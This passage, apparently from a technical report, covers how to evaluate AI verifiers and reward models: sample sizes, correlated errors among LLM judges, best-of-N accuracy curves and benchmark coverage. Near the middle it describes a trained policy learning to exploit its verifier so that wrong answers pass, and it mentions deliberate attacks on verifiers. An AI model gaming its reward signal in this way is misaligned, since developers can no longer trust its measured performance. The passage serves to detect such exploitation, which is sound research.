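For an error rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 items. For the false positive rate, all 385 items must be wrong answers. If 40% of a model's answers are wrong, the developer must collect and label about 960 answers to find that many.

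The 50 misleading answers in the invented example are enough to show that A is worse than B, but not that B is safe. B accepted 5 of the 50, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 4% to 21%.

Detecting rare errors requires larger test sets. If a verifier accepts none of 385 wrong answers, its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.8%, which is high enough for a large best-of-N search to find a wrong answer that passes.

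The formula also assumes that the verifier's errors are independent, but errors on the same solution often occur together. If n items come in groups of m and the errors within a group have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. The law data in *FindTheFlaws* has 522 sentences from 40 solutions, or about 13 per solution. With a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 154 independent sentences. *FindTheFlaws* accounts for this grouping in its confidence intervals, which are wide for the law data.

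### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Experts are expensive, so developers often have several language models label the items and trust the labels on which they agree. This agreement is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same errors. The formula used earlier for sentences also applies to judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

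Gupta and Joshi write that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes, a figure from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6.

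All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

However, Kohli took a third of the items from the ones people disagreed on most. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine judges who side with the 45 count as nine errors, although their reading may be defensible. The effective number of 2.18 therefore mixes shared mistakes with shared opinions on contested items. Kohli adjusted for how divided people were on each item, but this doesn't show whether the judges' shared answer to a particular item was reasonable. The effective number was also about 2.0 on a separate set of preference pairs, so contested items probably don't fully explain the result.

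*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from *RewardBench 2*. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent ones. Two judges were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With error rates of about 8%, when one judge was wrong, a given second judge was also wrong about 60% of the time.

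Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels, because every accurate judge disagrees with a wrong label. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of items, and 3% of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels alone would give the judges' apparent errors a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but their ten judges averaged only about 63% accuracy. Wrong labels account for a much larger share of the apparent errors of a judge that is right 92% of the time.

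When ten judges vote on the same 100 pairs of responses, their 1,000 votes are correlated, and treating them as independent can lead to false confidence in a comparison. In one category of questions, treating votes as independent gave a significant difference between responses in 79% of repeated samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

More independence doesn't always make a panel more accurate. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the *RewardBench 2* pairs, while the three judges from different companies were right on 93.3% on their own. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict a majority vote's accuracy, and they recommend checking any panel against a small set of trusted labels. For this evaluation,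 the trusted labels should come from all four sets, since judges that are reliable on sums may still make the same mistakes on misleading answers.

### Best-of-N and a second test after training

The fixed sets don't show what happens when a developer searches for high scores, so the evaluation also needs a best-of-N curve. The developer can calculate the whole curve from one large sample of M answers to each question. Rank the answers by score. The answer at rank r is the best of N random answers with probability

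C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up these probabilities for the correct answers gives the accuracy of best-of-N. Suppose a verifier ranks four answers in the order wrong, right, right, wrong. The accuracy is 50% for one sample, 50% for two, 25% for three and zero for four. A trial that stopped at two samples would have missed the problem.

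A reward model that is good at selecting answers isn't necessarily good for training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found that benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with accuracy in best-of-16 selection. But when they used 17 of the models to train policies, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped when they came from a different starting model than the policy. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

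The developer should therefore train a policy on the verifier's scores and repeat the measurement on its new answers. Labelers should judge a mixture of answers from before and after training without knowing which are new. The false positive rate can rise without exploitation, because a better policy's few remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 45%. If the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 5%, wrong answers that pass go from 2.5% of all answers to about 2.3%. If the share stays at 50%, they rise to 22.5%, and the policy has probably learned to exploit the verifier.

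The reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose includes this repeat measurement. They recommend that a training study report:

- the verifier's version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation
- both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training
- the results of deliberate attacks on the verifier and the share of invalid responses
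- a trusted reward next to the training reward, and both the best and the final checkpoint
- results for several random seeds and more than one model family, with random rewards and rewards for format alone as baselines
- audited reference labels, and benchmarks published after the model's training data ends

The protocol has no item for disagreement among raters. A study with contested answers should add the number of raters per item, their individual verdicts and the lowest possible squared error.

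### What current benchmarks cover

The table lists the sets and measures in several existing benchmarks. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes *RM-Bench* as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and of bias toward style.

| Benchmark | Sets covered | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| *JudgeBench* | Keyed, with subtle errors | Correct choice between two answers, in both orders |
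| *RewardBench 2* | Keyed, including questions with several right answers | Right answer scored above three wrong ones |
| *RM-Bench* | Keyed, with changes in style | Accuracy |
| *FindTheFlaws* | Keyed, with some deliberately written flaws | F1, and whether the verifier identifies the error |
| *Long-form RewardBench* | Keyed maths, model-labelled preferences, and hidden errors | Choice of the best response |
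| *VerifierBench* | Keyed and misleading | J, and false positive rate on attacks |
| *PLawBench* | Legal answers, a sample of them graded by three experts | Points earned out of the total; correlation with the experts only for choosing the judge |

*JudgeBench* (2024) has the most careful control for style. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions that got at least one right and one wrong answer. Both answers in each of the 350 pairs come from the same model, so a judge can't choose correctly just by recognizing a better writer. The judge must also give consistent verdicts when the answers swap places. GPT-4o did little better than guessing as a judge, but that result is weak evidence about current judges, and the questions were ones that GPT-4o itself struggled to answer consistently.

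Some questions in *RewardBench 2* have several right answers, none of them contested. For example, "red" and "green" are both right answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. The test measures whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. For safety questions, Malik and colleagues deliberately kept to cautious choices where users might disagree.

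*FindTheFlaws* seems to have excluded contested items during construction. Recchia and colleagues tested models only on questions that experts had marked as unambiguous and ready to use, which removed 97 of 319 medical exam solutions but none of the 190 maths solutions. They also left out sentences without a majority verdict. The published counts imply that the test omitted about 24% of the law sentences and 21% of the surgery sentences, compared with 14% for Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. Some of the omitted items may just be badly written, but they would be a good place to start looking for contested ones.

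*FindTheFlaws* tests whether a verifier rejects an answer for the right reason, which most benchmarks don't. In one subset, each argument has the correct conclusion about whether a program works but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault 40.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% for human experts. Agreement among the experts was also low, so some of these faults may be contested.

None of the measures in the table compares a verifier with the full spread of expert opinion. A developer could combine existing keyed and misleading sets, but would have to build most of the contested set from scratch.

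### Results that would count against the claim

The developer should decide in advance which results would refute the claim that maths-trained verifiers fail outside maths. The most direct evidence against it would be a maths-trained verifier whose error rates on keyed medical items were both within a few percentage points of the medically trained verifier's. With 385 wrong answers and false positive rates near 10%, the developer could rule out a difference of more than about four points, but with 50 wrong answers, a similar result would be very weak evidence.

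If both verifiers did equally badly, the maths training would not explain the failure. The starting model might lack medical knowledge, or the items might be too hard for any verifier of that size. If the untrained starting model did better than both, the likely cause would be the training itself, whatever its subject.

On contested items, the claim would be wrong if the maths-trained verifier's squared error came close to the minimum across items with many different splits. The claim would also be much weaker if the verifier trained on expert shares did no better than the one trained on majority labels, because binary labels would then not be the main obstacle. On low-signal items, a maths-trained verifier would pass if its accuracy rose steadily as it abstained more often, at about the same rate as the medically trained verifier's.

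The maths-trained verifier would have to accept misleading answers no more often than plain versions of the same errors, while still accepting correct answers written in the same style as the misleading ones. It would then have to keep false positives rare on answers from a policy trained against it, in several runs and with more than one model family. A verifier could pass all the fixed tests and still fail this one, in which case the claim would be wrong about judging finished answers but right about training.
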